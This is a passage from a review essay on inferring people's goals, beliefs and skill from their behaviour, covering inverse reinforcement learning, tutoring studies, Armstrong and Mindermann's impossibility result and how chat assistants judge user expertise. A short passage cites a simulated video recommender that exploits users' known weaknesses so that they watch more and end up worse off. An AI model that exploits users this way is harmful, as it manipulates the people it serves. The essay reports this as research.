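|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares, but does not know the risk | 4 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| Knows the risk, but does not care | 0 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| Cares and knows the risk | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0.2% |

Standard IRL sets $b$ to 1 for everyone, which rules out the developer in the first row. If an assistant initially considers the remaining two developers equally likely, seeing one disabled check raises its estimated probability of indifference to 99.7%. This conclusion would be wrong if the user were the developer in the first row.

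### Fixing the goal to find out what a learner believes

A tutor who knows a person's goal can also use the choice rule to infer the person's internal model from their actions. Anna Rafferty, Michelle LaMar and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea in *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015).

They designed the method for educational games and virtual laboratories, where BKT is hard to apply. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, explains that a student in such a game takes many connected actions, which can't each be marked right or wrong. The method starts with a list of possible sets of beliefs, including common misconceptions. For each set, it calculates how likely the student's actions would be if the student held those beliefs and wanted to win. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability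 for each set.

In two lab experiments, the method recovered people's beliefs in a simple environment about as accurately as human observers did. *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, an earlier and shorter report by Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, describes a lab test of the method in more detail. Twenty-five people learned to fly a simulated spaceship whose buttons had unknown effects. Each button either usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it at random. After trying the buttons, participants had to enter six series of presses, each meant to take the ship from one place to another. They also chose from a menu what they thought each button did.

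The method's best guess about the buttons a participant used matched their stated beliefs in 73% of these flight plans. Some of the other plans were ambiguous. Suppose the ship has to go one step right and one step up, and someone presses A and then B. They may think A means right and B means up, or the reverse. In such cases, the method tended to give similar probabilities to every explanation that fitted, which is what a tutor would want. If the ship had to go two steps right and one up, pressing A twice and B once would show that they think A means right and B means up.

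The menus let Rafferty and colleagues compare the inferred beliefs with what people said they believed. That comparison is more direct evidence than a test score or a correct prediction, which makes this a better test than most of those in earlier sections.

Outside the lab, the researchers had to rely on indirect evidence. They applied the method to 127 students playing a game about cell biology, in which the player is a microbe that buys mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. From each student's purchases on one level, they inferred how many of each the student thought ideal. These inferred beliefs predicted scores on a later test, and the students who seemed to favour moderate numbers did best. That fits the game, where the microbe needs both but wastes resources if it buys too many.

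### Algebra mistakes that make sense to the student

*Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, by Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, later applied the method to algebra, letting people solve equations in any steps they liked. Someone who turns 2 + 3x = 6 into 3x = 6 + 2 has moved the 2 without changing its sign. This is good progress if they believe the sign stays the same, so the method counts the step as evidence for that misconception, whereas BKT would only record a wrong answer.

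The algebra model had six parameters, four for misconceptions of this kind and one for arithmetic. The sixth, which Rafferty and colleagues called planning, was $\beta$ from the choice rule. It was low for people whose steps did not bring them closer to a solution, and also for people who gave up. A low value could therefore mean poor planning or a lack of interest, an ambiguity the engagement models also had. Rafferty and colleagues did not offer feedback on planning, partly because they thought such feedback might also need to address motivation.

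They then tested whether the diagnosis was useful. Of the 200 people they recruited online, 164 finished all three sessions. In the first session, participants solved 24 equations. In the second, some got a video and practice on their weakest skill, while others got them on a randomly chosen skill. In the third, everyone solved 24 more equations. Both groups improved, but the targeted group did not improve reliably more than the other.

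One reason may be that many learners are weak at everything or at almost nothing, so the choice of topic hardly matters. In slides on the study, Rafferty and colleagues report that targeting did help people who had mastered some skills and not others. This is plausible but comes from only part of the sample. People also improved more if their feedback covered a skill they had not mastered, though they may have had more room to improve.

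All of these studies assume the student wants to solve the equation or keep the microbe alive. *Models for Understanding Student Thinking using Data from Complex Computerized Science Tasks* (LaMar, 2014) examines what happens when students' goals vary. LaMar used a related model in which $\beta$ measures a student's capability, and simulated peg solitaire players with high and low ability and high and low motivation. On data from the microbe game, the model's capability estimates agreed better with test scores than did those from a model that used only the results of each level. LaMar also compared versions of the model that fixed the reward with versions that estimated it from the data. Their capability estimates correlated at −0.43 in one comparison and −0.14 in another, so the assumption about what students wanted seems to have affected which students looked capable.

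### When both beliefs and preferences are unknown

The model that Evans and colleagues used to infer beliefs and preferences together also allowed for people who give in to temptation.

One of their examples is a map of a neighbourhood with a noodle shop, a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. Someone takes a longer route than necessary and ends up at the cafe. They may have wanted to eat there and avoided the direct route because it passes the donuts, or they may have wanted noodles, not known the noodle shop had closed, and settled for the cafe. If the model assumes the person started out confident that the noodle shop was open, it infers that they like noodles. If they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of whether they like noodles.

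Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route and showed a second route to 31 others. For each route, the three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the people and the model.

In another test, someone went to the donut shop on two days and took the detour on the third. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe, because the detour makes sense as a way of avoiding temptation. A version without temptation inferred that they preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% said the person preferred the cafe, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split given the margin of error of seven percentage points.

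These experiments show that the model and people draw roughly the same conclusions. They can't show that those conclusions are correct, because the person on the map had no actual preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues called for other ways to evaluate such methods.

### Learning the internal model first

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine first learned a person's internal model from tasks with known goals. They then held that model fixed and used it to infer what the person wanted on new tasks.

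The first stage is hard because the program has to infer what the person expected to happen from their choices. It can learn how the machine really works by recording what happens after each action, but that record doesn't include the person's expectations. If someone keeps firing a thruster too late, for example, they probably expect the craft to fall more slowly than it does.

Reddy and colleagues therefore searched for an internal model under which the person's actions would have been nearly the best available. They fitted a separate $Q$ for each known task, since each task has its own reward, and a single $\hat{T}$ for all of them. The fitting minimises

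$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log P_i(a \mid s) + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

where $i$ numbers the tasks. The first part is small when the choice rule makes the person's actual actions likely. In the second part, $\delta_i$ is the gap between the two sides of the formula for $Q$ given earlier. Keeping it small forces the values that explain the actions to follow from the same internal model, and $\rho$ sets how strictly.

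A single task with a known goal is not enough to identify a person's internal model. Suppose the person is trying to reach one square on a grid. If they believed that every button led towards that square, any sequence of presses would look sensible. Several different targets rule out that explanation, because the same button in the same place can't lead towards all of them. In principle the method could also learn from tasks with unknown goals, but Reddy and colleagues found this usually too difficult in practice, and theoretical work from the same period explains why.

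They also tried narrowing the possibilities by assuming that the person only expects moves that are actually possible. A person might then think a button moves them left when it moves them down, but not that it moves them across the whole grid. This helped in some cases where the person had the same misunderstanding everywhere, but had mixed effects when the misunderstanding changed from place to place.

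### Scrambled buttons on a grid

The first tests used simulated people trying to reach a target on a seven-by-seven grid. Each could move in four directions but had the buttons mixed up. The mix-up was the same everywhere for some and could differ from square to square for others. Reddy and colleagues collected 1,000 attempts at each known task. The method identified the mix-ups more accurately as the number of known tasks grew, and did much better when the mix-up was the same everywhere.

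They then tried to infer what the simulated people wanted. For example, a person whose target is to the left might keep pressing a "left" button that moves them down, and end up at the bottom of the grid. A program that assumes they know the buttons would conclude that they wanted to go down. One that has learned about the mix-up from earlier tasks can interpret the same presses as attempts to go left.

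Standard IRL failed to recover the rewards. IRL recovered them accurately when the internal model was learned first, from tasks with known goals. A third method learned the rewards and the internal model together, without the known tasks, and did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. This last result is the most relevant to an assistant, because it shows that allowing for mistaken beliefs was not enough and that most of the improvement depended on having seen the person pursue known goals.

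The test favored the two-stage method, though. The simulated people chose nearly the best action given their beliefs, as the method assumes, and they never noticed that a button was doing the wrong thing.

Reddy and colleagues also simulated a more natural mistake, based on people's tendency to underestimate inertia. The simulated user thought the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they change its speed, and so overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. The method correctly inferred that the user believed inertia did not exist.

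### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues next tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Participants received the rules and a short practice session, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Some played the assisted rounds first, so that improvement with practice would not favour one condition.

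The known goals were nine possible landing sites. To describe players' beliefs, the researchers varied seven settings of the game's physics and looked for the values under which the players' actions would have made most sense. The game's speed mattered most, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. In a slower game, forces are weaker and everything moves less between decisions. Players did seem to underestimate gravity, and they often crashed into the ground.

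The program used this estimate to help players without knowing where they wanted to land. When a player pressed a key, the program worked out where the craft would have gone next under the player's internal model, then fired whichever thruster would come closest to producing that result in the real game.

With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Both differences were large for such a small study (p < 0.0001). Players also rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages for five of them were:

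| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

The first row suggests that players knew from the start what they were supposed to do but lacked the skill to do it. In the next two rows, players without assistance mildly agreed that the game carried out their actions but disagreed that it carried out what they intended. Assistance changed the rating for intentions by 2.5 points, but its effect on the rating for actions was not statistically significant.

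The study is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that the method identified what players believed. Rafferty and colleagues had asked their spaceship pilots about their beliefs, but Reddy and colleagues did not ask their players. A player may know how fast the craft falls but be unable to react in time, and the resulting late presses would look like those of someone who believes the game is slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler model because the full one is too demanding.

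The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make landing easier by itself. A third condition that only slowed the craft would have shown how much of the benefit came from the lower speed. An assistant would need to help differently in the two cases, since a user with a wrong belief about gravity needs an explanation and one with slow reactions does not. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, addresses a related limitation by inferring goals from agents that can plan only a limited distance ahead.

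The Lunar Lander study also provides little evidence about differences between people. The program helped each participant using a model trained on earlier participants. The researchers later found that each person's own attempts produced the same model, so the study seems to have identified a mistake that beginners share. The study tested only whether the program could infer where a player wanted to go in the next moment. The claim that the method recovers a person's broader goals rests on the simulations.

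### People who are still learning

The two-stage method assumes a person's internal model does not change. Reddy and colleagues considered this reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine, such as a remotely operated robot, but still finds it unintuitive. The assumption fits beginners poorly. If the developer learns in April what the certificate setting does, an assistant using a model of their beliefs from March will misinterpret what they do in May.

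In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) instead modelled the person as learning from experience. Their program simulates a separate learner for each reward the person might be pursuing. It gives each learner the same experiences the person has had, updates the learner's beliefs, and checks which learner was most likely to act as the person does next.

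Their simplest example has two buttons and two kinds of fruit. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the fruits swap. An observer sees a person make two button presses, sees the fruit that follows each, and wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

Someone who already knows which button gives which fruit will tend to press the button for the fruit they like. A beginner who knows nothing about the buttons makes a random first press, which reveals nothing about their preferences. But a beginner who presses A, gets an apple and presses A again probably likes apples, and one who switches to B probably doesn't.

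With some added assumptions, it is possible to calculate how often an observer would identify the preferred fruit correctly. Let the preferred fruit be worth 1 and the other one −1, let $\beta$ be 2, and suppose the beginner judges a button entirely by what it gave the first time:

| Chance that the fruits swap ($\epsilon$) | Person who knows the buttons | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% |
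| 0.2 | 92% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% |

When the buttons are reliable, the knowledgeable person's choices are more informative than the beginner's. As the buttons become less reliable, the knowledgeable person has less reason to prefer one, so their choices reveal less. At 0.5 the buttons make no difference, so this person presses either one at random and the observer can only guess their preference. The beginner mistakenly reacts to each fruit as if their own choice had produced it, so an observer who knows about this mistake can still infer their preference.

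This is why a change in behaviour can tell us more about a person's goals than steady behaviour does. It also supports the earlier suggestion that the developer's reaction to a plain explanation of the risk is better evidence than the disabled check.

Giles and Chan confirmed the effect in a slightly larger artificial world, designed so that a knowledgeable person would behave identically under four different rewards. After 500 attempts, the knowledgeable person's behaviour had not helped the program distinguish the rewards. The program became almost certain of the right reward when it used a learner's choices and those choices contained little noise.

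### The cost of treating a learner as fixed

A more ordinary test used a five-by-five grid with a hole to avoid and two squares that gave rewards. Each reward could be any whole number from 0 to 4, which makes 25 combinations, so a program that had observed nothing would give the right combination a probability of 4%. Moves sometimes went sideways by accident.

When the program watched a learner but modelled their behaviour as fixed, it did only slightly better than 4%, even after 181 attempts. The reverse mistake, treating a knowledgeable person as a learner, was about equally bad. The advantage of watching a learner therefore depends entirely on modelling them as a learner.

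But the observer doesn't need to know exactly how a person learns. Giles and Chan varied one number that controls how much a learner relies on the final result of an attempt compared with their own estimates along the way. When the true value was 0.5, the program gave the right combination a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. That is five times the starting probability, though still far from certainty. Only assumptions near the extremes did as badly as ignoring learning.

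The errors from treating a learner as fixed were largest in the earliest attempts and shrank as the learner changed less. Giles and Chan take this as support for letting people practise before collecting data from them, as researchers commonly do. An assistant usually can't wait for people to practise, because beginners need help most during their first attempts.

Learners reveal more about their goals than knowledgeable people do only under some conditions. In the grid, learners revealed more when choices were noisy ($\beta$ of 2) and less when choices were precise ($\beta$ of 10). In a third set of tests, which used small, randomly generated worlds with 16 possible rewards, a learner revealed less than a knowledgeable person in a single attempt but more over a long series of attempts. A knowledgeable person keeps taking the same good route, while a learner tries many routes and reacts to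 each.

All the learners in these experiments were simulated, and they learned only from their own attempts, by a simple rule that was given to the program exactly or nearly exactly. People also learn by reading and asking others, and an observer may not see any of this. Giles and Chan could check their program's answers only because they had chosen the rewards themselves, and they left experiments with real people to future work.

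### Acting on an uncertain estimate

*Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a later simulation in which a program that doesn't know a learner's goal watches them search a grid, then chooses a demonstration to help them. In one case the learner wanted the purple target but could see only a small area around them. A program that assumed the learner made nearly perfect choices wrongly inferred that they could see everything and wanted the yellow target.

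Another program, with an accurate model of how such learners behave, avoided the error. After ten actions it still could not tell which colour the learner wanted, but it had established how far they could see. Because it estimated the two separately, it would have chosen a demonstration that suited a learner with a limited view, whatever their goal. The first program would have chosen one for somebody who could see the whole grid and wanted yellow, which would have been of little use.

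Lang and Forré (2025) have since applied the idea to people who judge an AI system's work. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, they propose modelling what an evaluator believes the system did, so that developers can interpret the evaluator's feedback. For example, if someone approves a program because they wrongly think the system tested it, their approval doesn't show that they accept untested code. Lang and Forré also analyse how much ambiguity about the evaluator's values remains after accounting for such beliefs.

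## 2017 to 2021: why behaviour alone cannot separate skill from goals

The methods that inferred goals from imperfect behaviour all relied on other information too, such as earlier tasks with known goals or an accurate model of how people learn. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that some such information is necessary. Even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not work out from that alone what the person wants.

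### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward and a planner. The *reward* is what the person is aiming at. The *planner* is whatever turns those aims into actions, including the person's knowledge, reasoning and mistakes. If the planner $p$ takes the reward $R$ and produces the behaviour $\pi$, then

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows only $\pi$, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. Each of these would explain why the developer disabled the certificate check:

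| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Careful beginner | Chooses sensibly but does not know what the setting does | A working application and safe passwords |
| Careless expert | Knows everything and chooses perfectly | A working application, however unsafe |
| Self-defeating expert | Knows everything and always picks the worst option | An application that does not work |
| Creature of habit | Does the same things whatever the reward | Nothing at all |
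| Lover of this edit | Does whatever is most rewarding right now | Doing exactly what the developer did |

A beginner with careful aims and an expert with careless aims can give the same command, and an assistant mainly has to work out which of the two it is helping. The other explanations are absurd, but the user's behaviour alone does not rule them out.

The proof that any reward fits any behaviour takes one line. A person who acts purely from habit ignores the reward, so they could want nothing, love security, hate it or want money and still act the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an assistant then does on the person's behalf, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward.

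They also give a more natural example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites, but calling is sensible under both. Most people could settle the question by watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards, but only because they would assume that she uses what she knows to get what she wants.

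### Ambiguity with a perfect planner

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous even when the person plans perfectly. For example, doubling every reward changes no choices. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the situation. This ambiguity is often harmless, because the remaining candidate rewards lead to the same actions in the environment where the expert was observed. Watching the expert in enough other environments narrows the candidates further.

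The ambiguity between skill and goals that Armstrong and Mindermann identified can persist no matter how many tasks the observer sees. It also matters more for an AI assistant, because a careful beginner and a careless expert need different help.

The lover of this edit has a counterpart in economics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

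which makes an action $a$ more rewarding the more often the person takes it in situation $s$. It fits any record of behaviour perfectly but can fail when circumstances change. An assistant using it would keep disabling the check after the server had a valid certificate, because it would have learned that the developer likes disabling checks. A review of travel research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), warns of a similar problem, in which a learned reward absorbs beliefs and constraints that the model left out. Commuters who have never heard of a faster bus could seem to dislike buses.

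### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any explanation of a user's behaviour, a program can work out the behaviour it implies and then, with a few more lines of code, describe that behaviour as pure habit. The habit explanation is therefore never much more complicated than the simplest explanation of any kind. The same is true of the explanation that the user wanted to make exactly this edit.

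This does not show that a sensible explanation would be more complex than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that it would be, because it has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways people more when they are buying chocolate than when they are buying wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences. They call this part a conjecture, and it is the weakest step, because a sensible explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour, which is complicated too. Simplicity also seems to serve physicists well, even though one could rewrite the laws of physics as a bare list of events.

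The self-defeating expert is harder to dismiss, because reversing both the planner and the reward of any explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. In the choice rule from the research on mistaken beliefs, behaviour depends only on each action's value multiplied by $\beta$, the person's reliability. The developer who cares about security and knows the risk had a $\beta$ of 2 and valued disabling the check at −3 compared with fixing the certificate. A developer with a $\beta$ of −2 who valued it at +3 would be just as unlikely to disable it, because both products are −6.

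The problem also arises in current methods for learning from several experts' judgments. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), the chance that an expert prefers one option to another depends on the expert's trust level multiplied by the difference in reward between the options. Reversing the signs of the reward and every expert's trust level leaves all the predictions unchanged, so adding more experts can show which of them agree with each other but not which side is right.

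Preferring simpler explanations would not help much with the developer either. The careless expert may even be the simpler explanation, because describing the careful beginner requires specifying what they do not know.

### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions which they did not learn from observation alone. These *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example, "people rarely try to defeat their own purposes", rules out the self-defeating expert. Choosing between the careful beginner and the careless expert requires a more specific assumption, such as "first-time deployers usually do not know this setting".

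Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, say that programmers may build assumptions into a system without noticing, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They compare these assumptions to the labels in a training set, and say that learning human values must be "at least semi-supervised".

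### Learning how a person plans

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two such assumptions. The first was that the rewards for some tasks are known. The program trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning on those tasks, then used the network to infer rewards on others. The second was that the person plans fairly well. The program started with a network trained to plan almost perfectly, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

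Both methods also assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. The people were simulated, and they moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the chance of slipping sideways. There were six kinds of planner, each of which also had a noisy version. Each experiment used 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the first method was given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

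Shah and colleagues then planned perfectly with each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned. For comparison, the table also shows how often each method predicted the moves of perfect planners when the walls had changed.

| Method | Reward earned, all 12 kinds | Reward earned, perfect planners | Moves predicted, perfect planners |
|---|---|---|---|
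| Assume perfect choices | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assume noisy choices | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Know some rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Start near perfect, then adjust | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learn both from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner, assume perfect choices | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Knowing some rewards improved results by about ten percentage points over the better of the usual assumptions. Learning both parts from scratch predicted the most moves correctly but recovered almost nothing of what the simulated people wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest. The exact planner predicted few moves correctly, probably in part because several were often equally good, but it nearly always found the right reward.

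Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from the neural network's planning errors far outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. That is true for people who choose without noise. But when people's choices were noisy and they underestimated their chance of slipping, the exact planner reached only 9% of the maximum, compared with 79% for the method that was given some rewards. Real people's choices are noisy, so the learned planner looks more useful than the paper's summary suggests. An exact planner that also allowed for noise might have done better than either.

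### When mistakes reveal more

A person's mistakes can make their aims easier to infer if the observer models those mistakes correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control. In small random environments, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

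Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Chan and colleagues scored inference by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, so lower is better. The last column shows the log loss converted back to a probability.

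| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four equally likely rewards, 25% is what an observer would start with, so the far-sighted drivers revealed essentially nothing.

Not every mistake helps an observer infer a person's goals, and many of the settings that Chan and colleagues tried made inference worse. The careful beginner's mistake is especially unhelpful, because someone who doesn't know the risk behaves the same way whether or not they care about security.

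A wrong model can be worse than making no inference. When Chan and colleagues modelled irrational people as merely noisy, the results were sometimes worse than the starting guess. If the developer did care, the assistant that became 99.7% sure of the developer's indifference would have raised its log loss from 0.69 (even odds) to about 5.9. But the model need not be exact. In many cases, a model with the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

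Knowing someone's weaknesses also makes it easier to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender that had data on both what users enjoyed and which tricks worked on them. Users watched 77% of its suggestions to the end and were worse off than if they had done something else. When the recommender instead picked what they would most enjoy, they finished 46% and were better off. This result follows from how they set up the simulation, but it is a reason to limit what a system may do with an estimate of someone's skill.

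### Weaker assumptions about the person

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how little an observer can assume about a learner and still infer their preferences. It first assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify the learner's favourite option but not, in general, how much they like the others. For example, a developer who always uses the same library may find the alternatives useless or just as good.

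A learner who sometimes picks worse options, but picks better ones more often, reveals more about their values. Suppose a learner settles into choosing three libraries 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. If $\beta$ is 2, the first library is worth 0.63 more to them than the second. If $\beta$ is 1, it is worth 1.25 more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows $\beta$ can learn the full set of values this way, but $\beta$ is again information about the planner.

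*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead combines demonstrations from several imperfect people and keeps only the rewards under which none of them falls too far short of the best behaviour. The limit on each person's shortfall serves as the normative assumption.

### What an exercise adds

Tutoring software gets its outside information by setting the task. The task supplies the reward, so the student's steps become evidence about the planner. This relies on the normative assumption that the student wants to solve the exercise, which no record of clicks could establish. But the assumption is fairly safe in many classrooms, and someone can check it by asking or watching the student. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about tennis. Assuming that a server wants to win the game makes it easier to infer what the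 server believes about each kind of serve, although the analyst still has to restrict the form those beliefs can take.

An assistant can then use what the tutor learns about a person's planner to interpret choices with unknown goals, as in Reddy and colleagues' two-stage method. Suppose an assistant assigns a 50% probability that a developer cares about security and, independently, a 50% probability that they know what the setting does. With the choice rule and values used earlier, a disabled check would raise the probability that the developer does not care to 67%. If the developer had first passed an exercise on certificates, and the assistant assigned a 95% probability that they understood the setting, the same disabled check would raise the probability that they do not care to 95%.

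*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that known goals help. Its method trains a network on tasks with known rewards to infer reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network matched or beat the earlier known-reward method for every kind of simulated person.

They also tested simulated robot arms that circled the mirror image of the real goal, behaviour close to that of the self-defeating expert. After training on 1,280 tasks, the system inferred the goals well enough to score 0.93, where 1 means staying at the goal throughout. Training on the true rewards gave 0.96, and methods that imitated the demonstrations scored below zero. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations per task, the system's score fell to 0.50.

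### When the goal or the skill does not carry over

A student who games the system has not adopted the tutor's goal, so the tutor is wrong about the student's reward. Suppose the assistant sets the developer an exercise in making a secure connection, and the developer disables the check. If the assistant is certain that everyone doing the exercise is trying to make the connection secure, it will become 99.7% sure that the developer doesn't understand the setting. Earlier, it was equally sure that the developer was indifferent. It could be just as wrong here, because an expert in a hurry would also disable the check.

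The assistant can allow for this by treating the goal as likely rather than certain. The table is based on the assumptions that there is initially a 50% chance the developer understands the setting, and that anyone who ignores the exercise's goal does not care about security.

| Share of people who adopt the exercise's goal | Chance that the developer does not understand the setting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% |
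| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 0% | 50% |

An exercise is still good evidence of skill if most people take it seriously, but if half of them rush through it, the assistant needs some other sign of who was trying.

Even a student who tries hard may plan differently on other tasks. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan the same way on similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different domains. Similarly, the system from Schwarzer and colleagues works only if people behave the same way when using it as they did in training. If it had learned from arms that circled the mirror image of the goal, it would probably go to the wrong place when an arm circled the real goal.

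Some students of the Lisp tutor seem to have learned rules that worked only inside the tutor, and the server specialist described by Fahl and colleagues made a beginner's mistake in a mobile app. Suppose only half of the developers who understand certificates in the exercise would recognise the same risk in an unfamiliar library. After seeing the disabled check, the assistant would then be 66% sure that the developer does not care, instead of 95%. It would have been about as sure without the exercise.

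## How language-model assistants estimate a user's expertise

A language-model assistant rarely sets exercises. Its users choose their own tasks and mostly ask questions instead of answering them, and nobody grades what they type. The assistant has to judge their expertise from indirect signs, such as their wording, technical vocabulary, mistakes, typing, past questions and what they have said about themselves. Each sign can also have a cause other than skill.

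### Wording and jargon

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Siyan, Zhang et al., Adobe, 2025) compared 781 queries from intermediate users of a business software platform with 417 from experts. The experts wrote longer sentences (11.0 words against 9.7) and used nearly twice as many of the platform's own terms (0.19 per query against 0.10). A language model rated each query from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert), and its ratings averaged 0.53 for the experts and 0.43 for the intermediates. All these differences were statistically significant, but they are too small for a single query to reveal much about its writer's expertise.

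Technical terms are weaker evidence of expertise when beginners often use them too. Suppose one user in five is an expert, and technical terms appear in 60% of experts' messages and 20% of beginners'. By Bayes' rule, one message containing technical terms raises the chance that the user is an expert from 20% to 43%. But a beginner whose deployment has failed will probably paste in the error message, which is full of technical terms. If beginners' messages contain such terms as often as experts' do, the estimate should stay at 20%.

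Siyan and colleagues ran into this problem in a later experiment, in which people took a timed certification exam on the platform with an AI assistant's help. The pattern in the queries reversed:

| Users | Length in words | Platform terms | Rated expertise (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.1 | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| Intermediates | 9.3 | 1.60 | 0.31 |
| Experts | 10.8 | 1.22 | 0.44 |

The novices looked like experts because their queries repeated the exam questions, often word for word, although the researchers had asked them not to copy. Siyan and colleagues suggest that the novices did not know how to break the questions down. An assistant that estimated expertise from these queries could have given the novices short answers full of jargon.

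### Answering above or below the user's level

The Adobe study adapted its rating prompt from *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), which examined 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. For each conversation, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rate the user's expertise from the user's messages alone, the assistant's expertise from its replies alone, and the level of user for whom those replies seemed suitable.

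| Rating | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Proficient | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's level | 63.9% | 12.6% | 16.7% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Level the replies seemed to assume | 25.7% | 14.7% | 37.2% | 21.3% | 1.1% |
| Assistant's level | 17.3% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 34.9% | 42.4% |

Copilot answered at a proficient or expert level in 77% of conversations. It seemed to overestimate the user's expertise in 57% of conversations and underestimate it in 4%.

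Users did not seem to mind much when Copilot overestimated their expertise. People at every level were generally more satisfied when Copilot answered at a high level, according to a score that another model-based method calculated from the conversation. Satisfaction fell when Copilot answered below the user's level, and the score turned negative once the gap reached one level. The gap mattered mainly in complex tasks, where its size had a correlation of −0.29 with satisfaction, compared with −0.04 in simple tasks. But people wrote more when Copilot's level was close to their own.

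These results are correlational, and there is another possible explanation for users' lower satisfaction when the assistant answers below their level. Oddly, the assistant was rated novice in 17.3% of conversations but intermediate in only 1.7%. Some of the "novice" replies may have been refusals or plain failures, which would annoy any user, especially an expert with a hard task. The low satisfaction would then partly reflect bad answers rather than a wrong estimate of the user's expertise.

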